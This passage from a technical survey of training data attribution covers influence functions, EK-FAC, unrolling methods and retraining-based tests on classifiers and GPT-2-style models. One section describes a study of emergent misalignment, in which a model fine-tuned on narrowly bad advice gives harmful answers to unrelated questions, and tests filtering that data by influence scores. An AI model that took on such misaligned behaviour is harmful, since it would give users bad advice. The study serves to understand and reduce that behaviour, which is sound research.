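|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, these correlations are imprecise. Most randomly chosen examples also have tiny effects, which are hard to rank. Koh and Liang found a much better match with retraining when they tested the 100 most influential examples instead.

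The PBRF is a good standard for checking a fast approximation such as EK-FAC, because it isolates errors from the calculation. But an approximation that matches the PBRF closely may still fail to predict the effect of removing data. The test also doesn't apply directly to normalized scores, which no longer estimate the size of a change.

Better approximations of the inverse Hessian may be worth the effort even though the solver errors are small. In tests that removed many examples at once from the training data of small digit classifiers, Hong and colleagues found that more accurate curvature generally improved predictions of retraining, and Wang and colleagues found the same for more accurate solvers.

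### Randomness between training runs

Leave-one-out retraining is an unreliable standard for a large network, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose that deleting an example raises a query's loss by 0.01 on average, but the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in loss between one run with the example and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is too large for a single pair of runs to give a useful estimate of the effect. Measuring the effect to within a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Some of the near-zero correlations in the table may therefore be due to noise in the retraining rather than errors in the scores.

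In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random outcome. Attribution should then predict how the whole distribution of results changes when the data change, rather than the result of one run, so averaging over runs becomes part of the definition of attribution. They also derive influence functions from this framework as a limit of unrolling, which follows an example's effect through each step of training. The derivation does not assume that the loss has a single minimum.

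### Unrolling and SOURCE

A simplified case shows how unrolling leads to the influence function. Suppose a model trains by plain gradient descent on all n examples, with step size η. Leaving out z changes every step by η/n times its gradient, g. In a direction with curvature k, each later step multiplies that change by 1 − ηk. If the gradient and curvature stay constant, the total change after T steps is

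(g/n) · [η + η(1 − ηk) + … + η(1 − ηk)^(T−1)] = (g/n) · [1 − (1 − ηk)^T] / k

As T grows, this approaches g/(nk), the influence function's prediction. The sum is the same geometric series that LiSSA uses to invert the Hessian.

For a shorter run, the two differ in flat directions. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a direction with curvature k = 1 gets the full factor of 1/k = 1, but one with curvature 0.01 gets a factor of 63 instead of 100. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as damping.

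The gradients and curvature change during real training, so SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse introduced in 2024, divides training into segments. It applies a sum of this kind within each segment and carries the result forward through the later ones. It can therefore account for a model that hasn't converged, but it requires checkpoints from the whole run and more computation than a score from the final model. *Under the Influence* excludes SOURCE from its tests because the method scales poorly to many queries.

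In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow every training step. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which sets the size of its steps using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Leaving out an example changes both averages, and so changes later steps. Deng and colleagues developed a formula that includes these effects.

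To test it, they left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in a query's loss. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
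| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. The formula treats each step as linear, and the resulting errors grow with step size and accumulate over the rest of training. For steps near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digit models.

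In four experiments, selecting examples during training by their estimated effect two to ten steps later worked at least as well as selecting them by their effect on the finished model. Looking only a few steps ahead misses long-term effects but accumulates less error.

The test measures the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. This differs from removing the example from the dataset, because a model that trains for several epochs sees each example several times. The results show that ignoring the optimizer can make influence scores less accurate, but not how well the corrected scores predict the effect of full removal.

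### Removing grammar rules and facts

Another approach is to remove all the text that should teach a model a particular rule or fact, confirm that the model no longer learns it, and check whether the influence scores identify the removed text. *Under the Influence* uses this design for four grammar rules and for facts about the world. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that their filters matched. They then scored a sample of about 5 million sentences, using only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

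The table shows results for the models trained on the most text. The last column is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the rule or fact, for the best of three methods.

| Material removed | Accuracy with full data | Accuracy after removal | Highest share in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
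| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, doing best on all four grammar rules and only slightly worse than TrackStar on facts. Gradient cosine, which ignores curvature, did worst throughout. All three used unit-length normalization, so this is evidence that accounting for curvature helps even after normalization.

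The test itself may partly explain the low results for facts. For Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. But the accuracy figures imply that about 160 other facts went from wrong to right after the researchers removed the sentences that support them. Removing a competing answer could explain some of these gains. For example, a model that has seen less about Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. Randomness between training runs could explain others, since the researchers used only one random seed. If so, some of the 261 losses probably happened by chance too, and there was no responsible sentence to identify using the scores.

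Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one. Fragments without a finite verb made up 22% of the top results, which *Under the Influence* attributes to unit-length normalization. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it included no unnormalized scores for comparison.

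The researchers also compared several ways of reducing the computation. When they scored sentences from projected gradients, EK-FAC's top ten contained the relevant grammar 56.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC, so EK-FAC's extra pass over the data brought almost no benefit. A faster version that combines the projection with K-FAC's rescaling reached 54.1%.

Compressing the queries instead, as Grosse and colleagues did, gave noticeably different rankings. On a small set of 16 query pairs for each rule, the rank correlation with the other versions was only 0.20 to 0.75. Yet the share of relevant sentences was at most six points below the best. Two approximations can therefore do about equally well on this test while ranking most of the data differently. The test shows whether top examples have a particular property, not whether the model would change most without them.

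### Removing the most influential sentences

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests the ranking by removing the sentences with the highest scores. The researchers trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammar rules, they set aside the sentences that directly show the rule and ranked the rest using EK-FAC and the ℓ-relative version of RelatIF. The query covered several hundred pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, with more weight on pairs that were harder for the model.

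They then removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained each model with the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. On new test sentences, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 rules in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words, chosen with BM25, had much less effect.

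The scores were also specific to each rule. Removing the sentences chosen for a rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on other rules by only 0.3. This is strong evidence that normalized scores can be used to find data that matter for a particular query, instead of the same sentences every time. The experiment didn't test ordinary scores, so it doesn't show that normalization caused this specificity. Barshan and colleagues compared the two kinds of scores in logistic regression by deleting one training example at a time. Deleting the examples RelatIF chose affected the query nearly as much as deleting those chosen by ordinary scores.

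For two rules, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. This caused about 60% of the extra drop caused by removing 60,000, so the sentences nearer the top seem to matter more. But removing large groups can't show whether each score is accurate, and the researchers don't claim that the scores predict the size of an effect.

Some of the largest drops are also hard to interpret. Accuracy on questions such as "Should I ever join?" fell from 31% to 3.7%, but random guessing would score 50%. The model hadn't learned this rule to begin with, so removing the sentences may only have strengthened its preference for certain wordings.

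The researchers fitted EK-FAC with the empirical Fisher, although Grosse and colleagues had warned about it. In a preliminary check on one rule, this barely changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the ranking from the true Fisher.

Computing the influence scores, including fitting EK-FAC, took 190 GPU-hours on L40S GPUs. Training the 275 models to test the scores took about 5,700 GPU-hours on faster H100 GPUs. Even for small models, testing the scores took about 30 times as many GPU-hours as computing them.

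### Filtering harmful advice

Retraining takes less compute when it only repeats fine-tuning, because each run is short. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used retraining to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. They asked the model each of 44 questions ten times and had another language model rate the answers.

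To build the query, they combined the gradients of the model's own answers, giving aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs. Like the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence, this largely cancels what all the answers share. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained the model 12 times for each method of choosing them. These are the results for career advice:

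| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the WildGuard safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the bottom tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly declined in between, so the middle of the ranking is informative too. This is a stronger test than removing only the top examples.

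The scores may partly measure how much a model learns from an example in general. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data also learned the narrow task less thoroughly, giving bad advice in the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine, which took much less computation. This differs from the grammar tests, where curvature clearly helped. For a researcher filtering a small fine-tuning set for one broad behavior, gradient cosine may be good enough. Paulo and colleagues used it on ten more models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential fifth led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

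Computing the scores on a different model was less reliable. The scores for car advice had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between most pairs of models, but those for careers and education were sometimes negatively correlated. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models, the effect on misalignment was generally smaller. Using a small model to score data for a large one would save computation, but for this behavior it could select the wrong examples.

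Like the deletion tests on music models, this experiment measures the combined effect of many examples. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in a group, so a method can pass the test without accurately predicting the effect of deleting any single example.

### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth compared attribution methods with one another instead of retraining. For each of 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 random documents with 12 methods. They measured how closely the methods' full rankings matched, and how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher.

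The full rankings from plain gradient products and from Hessian-based scores were almost uncorrelated. Yet each method predicted fairly well which member of a pair the other ranked higher. For Adam-adjusted gradients and Hessian-based scores, the accuracy was 56% on general instructions and roughly 67% to 76% on the other four tasks, against 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking, which might explain why different methods often do equally well in practice.

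The measure of pairwise agreement suggests another explanation. A separate logistic regression was fitted for each query, with the difference between one method's scores for the two examples as its only input. This model can only keep that method's order or reverse it, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is close to zero, the two methods probably agree for some queries and give reversed rankings for others. Someone who used the method that needs less compute to remove harmful data would then sometimes remove the most helpful data instead.

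The disagreement may also come from the approximation of the Hessian, since Schoenegger and Roth used a simplified formula for its inverse instead of EK-FAC. Comparing the methods can't show which ranking is right. Schoenegger and Roth suggest testing in future work whether agreement on pairs predicts how well one method can replace another in practice.
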